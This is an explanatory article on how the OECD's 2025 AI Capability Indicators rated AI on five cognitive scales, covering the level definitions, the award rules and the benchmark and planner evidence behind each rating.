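# How the OECD's 2025 AI Capability Indicators rated AI on language, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and knowledge

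## What the ratings say and how a level was awarded

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) with those of people. Each scale covers one human ability and has five levels, from work that AI mastered long ago (level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on economic and social policy, published the scales in June 2025 as a trial, or "beta", version. Five of the scales concern cognition: language; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other four cover social interaction, vision, the handling of objects, and robotics. The OECD placed the best AI systems of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on the five cognitive scales.

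The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation developed the scales over five years with more than 50 outside experts, most of them computer scientists and psychologists. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) reports that 32 experts wrote the chapters of a companion technical volume and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD also runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and its post about the release on 3 June 2025, *From PISA to AI*, describes the team's long-term aim as "a PISA for AI", which would be a proper battery of tests. So far, the indicators consist of written descriptions and a judgement about where AI stands on them.

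### What the five levels mean

The OECD defines each level with a written description rather than a score. Level 1 covers problems that the field regards as solved, and the OECD's example is information retrieval by Google Search. Level 5 covers the full human ability. The levels in between reflect qualitative differences in what a system can do, so a system does not move up simply by doing the same thing faster or with fewer mistakes.

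On the problem-solving scale, for example, level 1 problems are fully specified, for instance as equations or logical constraints. Level 2 problems are stated in the usual technical terms of a field such as medicine or engineering. At level 3, someone describes the problem in everyday language, and the system has to turn that into a structured model by itself. At level 4, the system has to notice the problem in a complex social setting, without anyone describing it, and work out an approach. Level 5 adds messy real-world problems that draw on several fields and interact with one another.

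The OECD acknowledges that "the human ability" AI must match is that of average people on some scales and of experts on others. On the creativity scale, level 4 means AI is as creative as the general population, and level 5, the top level, requires work on a par with that of world-class creators.

### The ratings and the systems behind them

Each headline rating is for the best AI system of any kind in that domain, not necessarily a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce language, such as the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT. The table gives the headline ratings from the report's first chapter, where the OECD also comments on how LLMs performed. The LLM figure for problem solving comes from the full scale and the team's post.

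| Scale | Headline rating | What that level describes | System that earned it | Level given to LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Reliable command of meaning, broad knowledge, some reasoning, a variety of languages | LLMs | 3, at the lower threshold |
| Problem solving | 2 | Complex professional problems in a field's own technical terms | Symbolic AI, such as logistics planners | Nearer 1 |
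| Creativity | 3 | Valuable, novel and surprising output that departs well from the training data | AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitoring one's own understanding; informed guesses on partly familiar material | LLMs | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalising from stored knowledge to new situations, without learning in real time | LLMs and related generative AI | 3 |

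The headline ratings of 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 do not describe ChatGPT or any other single system. LLMs hold the top rating on language, metacognition and knowledge. On problem solving, they rate below symbolic AI, a much older kind of program that applies explicit rules or logic to formally stated problems, such as logistics planning. On creativity, they rate below AlphaZero, which plays board games. The last column gives the OECD experts' ratings for the LLMs of late 2024, which are 3, about 1, 2, 2 and 3.

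Even that column is less definite than it looks. In the third chapter, which contains the full scales, the OECD puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" on metacognition, while the first chapter gives only a 2. On problem solving, the third chapter credits LLMs with a level 3 skill, taking in a problem in ordinary language, but places them "more at level 1" for the kinds of problem they can handle. In its post, the team gives them a 1 without that qualification.

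### The award rule

The report contains two standards for how much of a level a system must master to earn it. In the first chapter, the OECD asks for "most aspects" of the capability described at the level, shown consistently and reliably. In the second, the OECD writes that AI ranked at a given level can robustly and reliably simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level.

The two wordings can be reconciled. According to the second chapter, any specific system may lack some aspects because of its design, and the scales reflect the general state of the art. "All" would then describe the field as a whole, and "most" would describe a single system.

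The language rating is hard to reconcile with that, however. The OECD's experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. They identified three limitations: weak analytical reasoning, an inability to learn dynamically, and hallucination (presenting false information as fact). They do not point to another language system that fills these gaps. LLMs still got a 3 because they had most of the other aspects of that level. Under a strict "all aspects" rule, they would have got a 2. The experts therefore seem to have required only most aspects, at least here, and that is the safer assumption when reading the other ratings.

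Neither chapter defines "most" or "reliably" numerically, and the wording of a level can matter as much as the rule for awarding it. In the short description of language level 3, printed beside the ratings, systems have "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". The full description requires only "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning. An LLM that reasons unevenly doesn't meet the short description but arguably meets the full one.

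The rule is clearer on two other points. First, the levels run in order of difficulty, so a strength at a higher level does not make up for a weakness at a lower one. LLMs could therefore meet part of level 3 on problem solving and still end up near level 1. Second, a few impressive cases are not enough to earn a level. Of the 120 computer vision applications examined for the vision scale, three were at level 4, but the headline rating stayed at 3 because performance at level 4 was not yet dependable.

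### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

All nine headline ratings, physical as well as cognitive, are 2s and 3s. The OECD calls this an indirect consequence of how its experts built the scales. They wanted each scale to trace a capability from AI's past to a hypothetical future in which AI fully matches people, so they put AI's past achievements at the bottom and later ones above them. Level 1 covers what is trivial for current systems, so no state-of-the-art system would be rated that low. Levels 4 and 5 mostly cover what AI could not yet do reliably, so the ratings fell at levels 2 and 3.

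The levels are ranks, and nobody has measured the distance between them, so a 3 does not mean 60% of human ability. The step from 3 to 4 might be much larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. If the experts had divided the same range into ten levels, the same LLM might have been rated 4 or 8 with no change in what it can do. A 3 on one scale is also not necessarily equivalent to a 3 on another.

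A rating is useful only alongside the descriptions of its level and the next one up. A 3 for language means that the best systems of November 2024 did most of what level 3 describes but did not reliably do most of what level 4 describes. Both claims can be checked, and the one about level 4 can go out of date. The team writes in its post that AI "is still well behind humans across all scales". Judging that claim requires the descriptions of levels 4 and 5 as well as the numbers.

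### November 2024, and the part played by judgement

The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, about seven months before publication. The newest model they considered was the preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers). They judged it still too brittle to change the problem-solving rating. Two more advanced reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, came too late to be considered. In its post, the OECD team leaves both to the next edition.

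The date matters more because the ratings mostly do not come straight from tests that anyone could run again. The OECD says that each scale would ideally rest on formal tests with comparable results for people and machines, but that for many areas such tests do not exist. The project used whatever evidence it could find, including competitions and analyses of individual systems, and experts filled the gaps. For language and metacognition, the project could draw on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It also identified benchmarks for each level of the problem-solving scale, but the report explains the rating itself by pointing to kinds of system, such as planners and model checkers. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the project worked from example systems. For knowledge, learning and memory, the evidence was an analysis of how systems are designed.

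There are also fewer tests for the higher levels. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but for the higher levels the experts gave estimates even where no solid measure existed. This is a problem because the next step for a better system would be from level 3 to level 4. The OECD acknowledges these limits, expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements, and invites them to send evidence.

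### What has happened to the ratings since

The OECD planned to update the indicators for the first time at the beginning of 2026, and regularly after that. A monthly survey of experts was also due to start that year. A European Commission note on the project's plans lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for 2026.

As far as the public record shows, the OECD has not revised its cognitive ratings of November 2024. The newest item on the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, is a paper of 26 May 2026 that applies the indicators to occupations. The most recent papers listed on OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy site, run to 17 November 2026 and include no new edition. The companion technical report, which the OECD published after the main one, explains the methods, responds to early feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness,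 but its abstract mentions no change of level.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reprints the ratings unchanged and builds four scenarios on them. If progress stalls, the five cognitive ratings in 2030 are the same as in 2024. If it slows, language rises to 4 and problem solving and metacognition to 3, while creativity and knowledge stay at 3. If progress continues at its recent pace, all five reach 4, and if it accelerates, all five reach 5. These scores are hypothetical, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. The experts the team consulted mostly expected an outcome between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, with low confidence.

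The paper's "stalls" scenario describes AI in 2030 that closely resembles the best systems of 2025, gives that AI the ratings of late 2024, and records the change from 2025 as roughly zero. In effect, it uses the old ratings as the 2025 baseline. Yet Hobbs and colleagues also report that during 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and in the world finals of a university programming contest. They seem to have used the old ratings because no other official ones were available, though they may have thought that none of this progress amounted to a full level.

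Two variants of the "stalls" scenario suggest what might earn a higher rating, and neither is very demanding. In one, AI gets better at solving problems in areas such as coding and mathematics but does not generalise well beyond its training data, and Hobbs and colleagues give it a 3 for problem solving. In the other, AI agents carry out simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, along with harder ones in software engineering, and the rating for metacognition rises to 3.

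The May 2026 paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's ratings with the demands of each occupation on all nine scales and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap" index. A small gap means high potential exposure to AI. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend on judgement, social interaction or non-standard physical work have larger gaps. The OECD stresses that the index does not forecast job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and what employers and societies choose to do.

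For example, in the 2025 report the OECD looked at one part of a teacher's job, adapting methods and materials to different students, and tentatively judged that it needs level 5 in language and level 4 in problem solving. AI's headline ratings are 3 and 2, so it falls two levels short on each. If AI has reached level 3 in problem solving since November 2024, the old rating overstates that gap by one level and makes the teacher's job look safer than it is. But the ratings also understate the gap, because the 3 in language belongs to LLMs and the 2 in problem solving to symbolic planners, and a school that wanted to hand over the task would need both abilities in one system.

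## Language and metacognition: ratings based on tests

The OECD's experts could compare the level descriptions for language and metacognition with LLMs' results on published benchmarks. For language, they surveyed many existing tests and judged which level each kind of test resembled. For metacognition, they took three small tests, estimated how much metacognition each question requires, and compared those estimates with how well LLMs answered.

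### Six dimensions of language

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, who wrote the OECD language scale, split language ability into six dimensions. Meaning covers words, grammar, discourse and style. Modality covers whether a system handles speech as well as text, and whether it can produce language as well as understand it. The other four are the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning about that knowledge, and learning. A higher level requires more on all six. The table paraphrases the middle levels.

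| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Grammatically correct language | Reliably correct meanings | Appropriate reading of context |
| Modality | Two modalities | Most modalities | All modalities |
| Languages | Those with the most data | A variety, even where training data are modest | A very diverse set, including some with little data |
| Knowledge | From one body of text | From several bodies of text | On the scale of the web |
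| Reasoning | Basic problem solving and analysis | Some problem solving, logic and social reasoning | Analysis of complex subjects |
| Learning | Retraining, perhaps with a new architecture | Fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) and post-processing | Continuous learning, with no major change of architecture between versions |
| Typical task | Parsing the grammar of a sentence | Scoring essays, classifying texts | Dialogue |

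The OECD puts Apple's assistant Siri at a low level 2. Siri knows less than ChatGPT, reasons less well and copes with fewer languages.

Researchers have built thousands of language tests, which they usually sort into roughly 40 types of task, such as translation or question answering. The OECD's reviewers sampled half of those types and looked at at least one major benchmark in each. They found that current AI performance on a type of task often matched one of the scale's levels. The individual tests are covered in the technical volume, so readers can't recompute the language rating of 3 from the main report alone.

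An earlier OECD chapter by Graham, drafted in 2022 and updated in 2023, gives an idea of what such a survey involves. Graham grouped 12 areas of language research by how well the best systems performed. Systems were already superhuman at information retrieval, and researchers were discussing human parity in translation, speech recognition and question answering. Five areas, including essay scoring and text classification, were at an advanced stage. Two kinds of dialogue and the analysis of sentence meaning were only at mid-level.

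The typical tasks on the 2025 scale run in a similar order, from keyword search at level 1 to dialogue at level 4. The order reflects how hard the tasks have been for machines, and people would rank them differently. Graham judged that a person needs specialist language competence to score essays but less than average competence to hold an open-ended conversation. A level 3 system can therefore do some things that most people can't and still fall short at open-ended conversation, which almost everyone does daily.

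Ratings based on benchmarks also change when the benchmarks do, and the OECD acknowledges that a type of task may change level when researchers make its tests harder. SuperGLUE, for example, replaced GLUE, a well-known set of language understanding tests, keeping its two hardest tasks and adding other difficult ones. In 2019, AI systems averaged 71.5 on SuperGLUE and people averaged 89.8. Graham found much higher scores on the leaderboard by October 2023, but warned that teams could submit up to six times a month and so tune their systems to the test.

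### Why LLMs only just reached level 3

*Overview of current AI capabilities*, the first chapter of the OECD's report, says LLMs such as GPT-4o have excellent access to world knowledge and a good command of many languages. On knowledge alone, they arguably fit level 4, which requires knowledge on the scale of the web.

Of the three weaknesses that held the rating down, only weak reasoning clearly counts against the full description of level 3, which includes some logic and problem solving. Hallucination also counts if "reliably correct meanings" covers the truth of what a system writes, but the description leaves that open. Level 3 requires improvement through fine-tuning and post-processing, which the OECD lists among the things LLMs do well, but it does not require dynamic learning. The inability to learn during use is therefore a reason to withhold level 5, which describes lifelong learning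 without separate training cycles, and perhaps level 4, but not level 3.

So LLMs probably met level 3 a little more comfortably than "the lower threshold" suggests. Reasoning was the main thing in doubt.

### Is a chatbot's conversation a level 4 task?

The system behind ChatGPT earned a 3. Someone who went by the scale's typical tasks alone would give ChatGPT a 4, because the scale lists dialogue as a typical task for that level and ChatGPT was built for dialogue.

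Graham's chapter helps explain the placement. Before ChatGPT, the evidence on open-ended conversation came from human judges who talked to chatbots and scored them out of 100 on several aspects of quality. The best models averaged about 52 across roughly 800 ratings. They wrote fluently but contradicted themselves, and could not reliably draw on knowledge or learn from the conversation.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the first draft. In the update, Graham called it a breakthrough but concluded that open-ended dialogue "may not yet have moved to an advanced level". ChatGPT still had trouble using what a user had told it, working out what words like "it" referred to, and bringing in up-to-date knowledge of the world. Graham also noted that no suitable benchmark existed for a single system that covers so many language tasks, so the assessment of ChatGPT's conversation was an expert's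 judgement.

A task is presumably typical of a level if doing it *well* takes the abilities of that level. ChatGPT could hold a conversation with level 3 abilities, but not to the standard the experts had in mind. The scale doesn't define that standard, and the six dimensions are a better guide to the rating than the example tasks.

### The metacognition scale

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen wrote the OECD's scale for metacognition and critical thinking. It has three dimensions:

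- critical thinking processes, meaning how far a task requires someone to assess a strategy and monitor progress;
- calibration, meaning how accurately a system judges whether it knows a fact or can solve a problem;
- identifying relevant information, meaning what a problem supplies and what its solution still needs.

Unlike the language scale, which describes systems, the metacognition scale describes tasks. Each level describes how much metacognition a task requires, without mentioning people or AI. A system's rating depends on how demanding a task it can handle.

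At level 2, the subject is partly familiar but ambiguous, some information is missing, and the system has to make informed guesses with suitable confidence. The OECD's example is an assistant that does a customer's weekly shopping from a list, on a budget. It weighs price against quality, replaces out-of-stock products with similar ones, and asks the customer only when in doubt. At level 3, the system has to combine familiar and unfamiliar ideas and critically evaluate its own knowledge. The example is a robot that finds a kind of door handle it has never seen and must look up how it works or try different options.

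The OECD judged that LLMs could monitor their own understanding and adjust their approach (level 2) but struggled to integrate unfamiliar information and evaluate what they knew (level 3). However, the evidence came from multiple-choice questions, not from tasks involving shopping or doors.

### The 180-question experiment

*Metacognition and critical thinking* (Jiang Chen, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de València, describes an experiment with the same three benchmarks that the OECD report names. Hernández-Orallo supervised the thesis, and Jiang Chen did the work with an OECD group on AI and reasoning skills. The experiment is probably similar to the evidence behind the rating.

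The three benchmarks come from BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of more than 200 tasks for language models:

- Evaluating Information Essentiality (68 questions) tests whether a model can tell which facts it needs. For example, is Cole, who plays for a basketball team, over six feet tall? The model learns that Cole is under seven feet and that everyone on the team is above 6 feet 1 inch, and must say which of these facts is enough. Only the one about the team is.
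- Known Unknowns (46 questions) tests whether a model recognises that it cannot know something, such as what Barack Obama ate for breakfast yesterday.
- VitaminC Fact Verification (66 questions) tests whether a short passage supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. If a passage gives a film's review score as 31%, the claim that the score is below 30% is false.

Jiang Chen wrote a rubric for metacognitive demand and had GPT-4 use it to grade each question from 1 to 5. GPT-4 also graded each question's difficulty on the same scale, without a rubric. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then answered the questions. Jiang Chen trained a small statistical model to predict from a question's grade whether the LLM would answer correctly, and checked the predictions on questions held back from training. If the demand grades predict failure better than the difficulty grades do, the benchmarks are testing something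 more specific than difficulty.

A question can get the highest grade for difficulty and the lowest for demand. One question asks how often Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails, and the choices are "Every Saturday night" and "Unknown". GPT-4 gave it 5 out of 5 for difficulty because the fact is so obscure. On a more detailed version of the demand rubric, which has a separate 10-point scale for each dimension, GPT-4 gave it the minimum of 1 on all three. Almost anyone can see that nobody knows the answer, so recognising one's own ignorance takes little effort.

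Jiang Chen measured the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"). If one question that the LLM answered correctly and one that it got wrong are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For comparison, Jiang Chen repeated the test with questions that were supposed to need little metacognition. These came from a pool of 867 questions in general benchmarks, on subjects such as algebra, chemistry and foreign policy.

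| Questions | Grade used for the prediction | AUC for GPT-3.5 | AUC for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition benchmarks | Metacognitive demand | 0.716 | 0.688 |
| Metacognition benchmarks | Plain difficulty | 0.679 | 0.707 |
| General benchmarks | Metacognitive demand | 0.603 | 0.651 |
| General benchmarks | Plain difficulty | 0.695 | 0.712 |

(For GPT-4 and plain difficulty on the metacognition benchmarks, the thesis has 0.688 in its summary but 0.707 in the detailed results and the discussion. The table uses the detailed figure.)

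Jiang Chen concluded that the demand grade was a better predictor than plain difficulty on the metacognition benchmarks. That was true for GPT-3.5, but plain difficulty did slightly better for GPT-4. With 180 questions, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of at least about 0.04, so differences of 0.04 and 0.02 could easily be chance. The general benchmarks support the rubric better, because the demand grade predicted less there, as it should if it measures something specific to metacognition. But GPT-4 gave a demand of 4 to many of these questions, which were not supposed to require metacognition. This suggests that the rubric also picks up ordinary difficulty.

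The results look weaker still when Jiang Chen analyzes each benchmark separately. The demand grade predicted no better than chance on Evaluating Information Essentiality (0.505 for GPT-3.5 and 0.502 for GPT-4) and hardly better on VitaminC (0.501 and 0.540). It worked only on Known Unknowns (0.662 and 0.693). All the Known Unknowns questions had low demand grades, while the other two benchmarks had more high ones. Much of the pooled result may therefore come from distinguishing between benchmarks rather than between hard and easy questions within a benchmark.

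Known Unknowns is the most encouraging case. On that test, plain difficulty predicted GPT-4's answers worse than chance, at 0.392, as one might expect if many of the questions resemble the one about Lincoln's toenails. Jiang Chen took this as a sign that Known Unknowns is the purest test of metacognition of the three, and that the other two mix in other kinds of difficulty. That seems right, but it means that most of the evidence on metacognition comes from the test's 46 questions.

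### From the grades to a rating of 2

The grades are uncertain. To check them, Jiang Chen asked seven people to apply the rubric to 20 questions. The average correlation between two raters was 0.397, where 1 would mean they ranked the questions identically. They agreed most on critical thinking processes (0.541) and least on calibration (0.274), which is arguably central to metacognition. GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.462 with the average of the human grades. GPT-4 also had the answer key while grading, and it was one of the two models being tested.

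The experiment did not measure calibration in the usual sense either. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%, so the direct test compares stated confidence with results over many questions. Jiang Chen discussed this method but chose a more general one that uses only right and wrong answers. A model can pick "Unknown" from two options and still be badly overconfident in open conversation.

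The experts also needed a pass mark to turn a model's answers into a level, because an AUC shows whether the grades predict failure, but not the level at which a model stops succeeding. The main report doesn't give a pass mark, which might explain why LLMs get a 2 in one chapter and "levels 2-3" in another. A model that answers many level 3 questions correctly, but not reliably, could get either rating, depending on how strictly the experts applied the award rule.

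None of the 180 questions had a demand grade of 5, so Jiang Chen estimated success at that level by extending a straight line from levels 1 to 4. The OECD stated that LLMs struggle with what levels 4 and 5 require. That may well have been true in 2024, but this experiment could not have shown it for level 5.

### A larger test of the same method

Hernández-Orallo and Jiang Chen developed the method further with a much larger team. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including the same three dimensions of metacognition, and had GPT-4o use them to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then tested 15 LLMs on these questions, from very old models to OpenAI's o1.

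This version fixes several of the thesis's problems. Each level of each rubric now has three example questions to anchor the grades. Agreement among five human raters averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The thesis's figure of 0.397 comes from a different measure, so the two are not directly comparable. GPT-4o's grades also closely matched the raters' agreed grades.

The predictions also improved, with an average AUC of 0.84 when they used all the demand grades and a measure of how easily a question can be guessed. When Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks from training, so that the predictor could not learn which benchmarks were hard, the average fell to 0.75. That is still far better than chance, and better than two rival methods that used the text of the questions. These figures are for the whole set of demands, so they give little information about how much the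 three metacognitive ones contribute.

Zhou and colleagues also define a model's ability on a dimension as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. On calibration, they found abilities of around 3 to 4, with little variation between models. On identifying relevant information, ordinary LLMs mostly levelled off at around 4, while reasoning models still had some success at the highest levels, in some cases beyond 5.

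These numbers are higher than the OECD's 2, but they do not contradict it. The scales run from 0 to "5 or above" and have their own rubrics, so a 4 there is not a 4 on the OECD's scale. The pass mark is also lenient. A model with an ability of 4 fails half the level 4 questions, while the OECD wants a level's abilities shown consistently and reliably. A stricter pass mark would lower every score, possibly by a level or more. The results do suggest that differences between abilities are lost in the OECD's single number, since reasoning models scored higher on relevant information but not obviously on calibration. There was already a hint of this in the thesis, where three separate demand grades predicted success for a family of older models better than one combined grade did, with an AUC of 0.744 against 0.635.

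Two of the old difficulties remain. Questions that demand metacognition also tend to demand abstraction and logical reasoning, so it is hard to tell which of these a model lacks when it fails. There are also too few very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had success rates well above zero. Others have begun to use the rubrics for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, including all three for metacognition, to pick smaller sets of benchmark questions that are cheaper to run. This suggests that people find the rubrics useful, but it does not test whether the OECD's rating is right.

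In the same study, Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were clearly better than ordinary LLMs at logical and quantitative questions. The OECD's main reservation about giving LLMs a 3 for language was their poor analytical reasoning, so the case for that rating is stronger than it was in November 2024. It is harder to test whether models reach level 4. Few questions in the 20 benchmarks made high demands on verbal expression, because most tests of LLMs require facts rather than conversation. High scores on such tests cannot show whether a model reads context well enough for the kind of dialogue level 4 describes.

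## Problem solving and creativity: ratings based on example systems

The experts rated problem solving and creativity by naming systems that illustrate a level, mainly logistics planners and AlphaZero. Such a rating is sound if the example fits the description of its level and LLMs fall short of that level.

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the problem-solving scale, found five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, but the OECD cites no scores from them. The benchmarks available to Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, who wrote the creativity scale, were less useful. Each covers one domain, and they mostly measure whether output works and how varied it is. Those measures help only at the lower levels of the scale.

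### One problem at four levels

Forbus and Kyllonen describe a problem's difficulty along four dimensions: the type of solution it needs, the range of alternatives to consider, the complexity of the expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a model and interpreting the result. The first two mattered most in early AI. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the last two, so the levels differ largely in how much of the problem someone has already set up for the system.

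A small staff rota shows the difference. Ana, Ben and Chloe each work either the morning or the afternoon. Let a, b and c mean that Ana, Ben and Chloe, respectively, work the morning.

| Level | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find values that make this true: (a or b) and (not a or not b) and (not b or c) and (not c) |
| 2 | Assign three employees to two shifts. Ana and Ben need different shifts, Ben's morning shift requires Chloe's, and Chloe is unavailable in the morning. |
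| 3 | Ana and Ben have fallen out, so keep them apart tomorrow. Ben can only do the morning if Chloe is on too, because she gives him a lift, and she's at the dentist until noon. |
| 4 | No request at all. The system notices that Ana and Ben have stopped speaking and that tomorrow's rota puts them together. |

The solution is always that Ana works the morning and the other two work the afternoon. But at level 3 the system has to infer that a visit to the dentist rules out the morning shift, and at level 4 it also has to detect that there is a problem.

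The rota example doesn't cover the qualitative reasoning in Level 2 or the social reasoning in Level 3. Qualitative reasoning means predicting how a situation will develop without exact numbers, for example that a pan left on the hob will boil and then boil dry. Social reasoning includes working out what people in a described situation feel or intend.

### Do planners belong at level 2?

The OECD gives three kinds of symbolic program as its level 2 examples: satisfiability solvers, planners and model checkers.

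A satisfiability solver takes a formula like the one in the table's first row and looks for values that make it true. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes the usual method. The solver gives one variable a value and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a rule that excludes the cause, then backs up and tries again. The rota requires no guessing because c is false, so b must be false, and therefore a must be true.

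A planner starts from an initial state, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London, where the plan is to load the package, drive and unload it. A model checker explores the states a design can reach and looks for any that break a rule, such as two green lights at the same crossing.

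The OECD argues for level 2 on the grounds that these programs are superhuman in well-defined domains. This argument is weak because the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes superhuman speed and accuracy as typical of the bottom levels. Level 1 of the problem-solving scale also explicitly lists planning and scheduling among problems stated in precise terms such as logical constraints, which fairly describes the input to a satisfiability solver.

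Model checkers have a better claim to level 2, which requires systems that can envisage many states and the transitions between them. Planners fall somewhere in between. A planner's input names trucks and cities, which are ordinary concepts in logistics, but a person first has to write out every condition and effect in a formal language. A strict reader could put planners and satisfiability solvers at level 1 with LLMs, which are supposed to rank below them.

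### Why the experts marked LLMs down

Anyone can type the level 3 version of the rota into ChatGPT, but the OECD said that brittleness caused by hallucinations kept LLMs, including o1-preview, from holding that level. It similarly rated socially interactive agents at level 3 for how they communicate but level 1 for the problems they can handle.

A month before the OECD finalised its ratings, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

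| Version of the puzzle | o1-preview's success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, ordinary wording | 97.8% |
| The same puzzles with disguised wording | 52.8% |
| The same puzzles with random strings for names | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 steps | 23.6% |
| Impossible puzzles, where success means saying so | 27% |

This was a large advance. The best earlier LLM had solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, and none had reached 6% on the disguised ones. But o1-preview's score fell by more than half when the names in the puzzles were changed, even though the logic stayed the same. The model also wrote out a full plan for 54% of the impossible puzzles. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every puzzle in the first three sets in an average of 0.12 seconds each.

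The o1 models had mixed results on problems stated in everyday language. o1-preview succeeded 10% of the time when it was given all the necessary travel information and asked for an itinerary of three to seven days. The smaller o1-mini solved 94% of a set of calendar problems. These results support the experts' description of o1-preview as brittle.

They may still have underrated the best system available, because they rated LLMs and symbolic programs separately. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that LLMs are good at translating problems between formats, so an LLM could translate a request into a planner's formal language, as level 3 requires, and leave the search to the planner. They also tried a different combination, in which a checking program sent o1-preview's errors back to it for up to ten rounds. Success rose from 23.6% to 98.2% on the long Blocksworld puzzles and from 10% to 65%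 on the travel task, though 65% is still not reliable.

### The models that came too late

Corrêa and colleagues have since compared DeepSeek-R1 and several newer models with planners that won sections of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave the LLMs no outside tools. They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and repeated the test.

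| System | Tasks solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

R1 would not have changed the OECD's assessment. It performed well below the planners and solved 41% fewer tasks when the names were changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Some of that robustness may come from memory, because its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the domains, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone. But in the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

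Planners keep some advantages over LLMs. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. Planners run on a single processor core, often in seconds, and are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while an LLM can return a plan that doesn't work, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan with separate software. This difference matters under an award rule that requires reliability. But the best planner solved only 65% of all the tasks, so a strict standard would count against it too.

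LLMs do worse on satisfiability. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. The paired scoring matters because many models call almost every formula solvable, which gets half the answers right but earns no credit. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, where only about a fifth of the runs finished. A conventional solver supplied the correct answers for formulas with up to 140 variables.

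*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) also reports the brittleness that worried the OECD's experts. Verma took five formulas describing too many pigeons placed in too few holes, relabelled the variables and shuffled the order. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%. Llama 4's accuracy hardly changed, but only because it had already got nearly all of the original formulas wrong. Neither is a frontier model, so the result is better evidence for the experts' 2024 judgement than for the abilities of AI in late 2026.

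### Hard problems in a field's own terms

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about satisfiability. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad the year before.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the conjecture with switches. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches allow about a thousand combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst-case time for any method also grows exponentially, at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n, where n is the number of switches.

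Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method for solving 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The method also counts all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the result, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms it.

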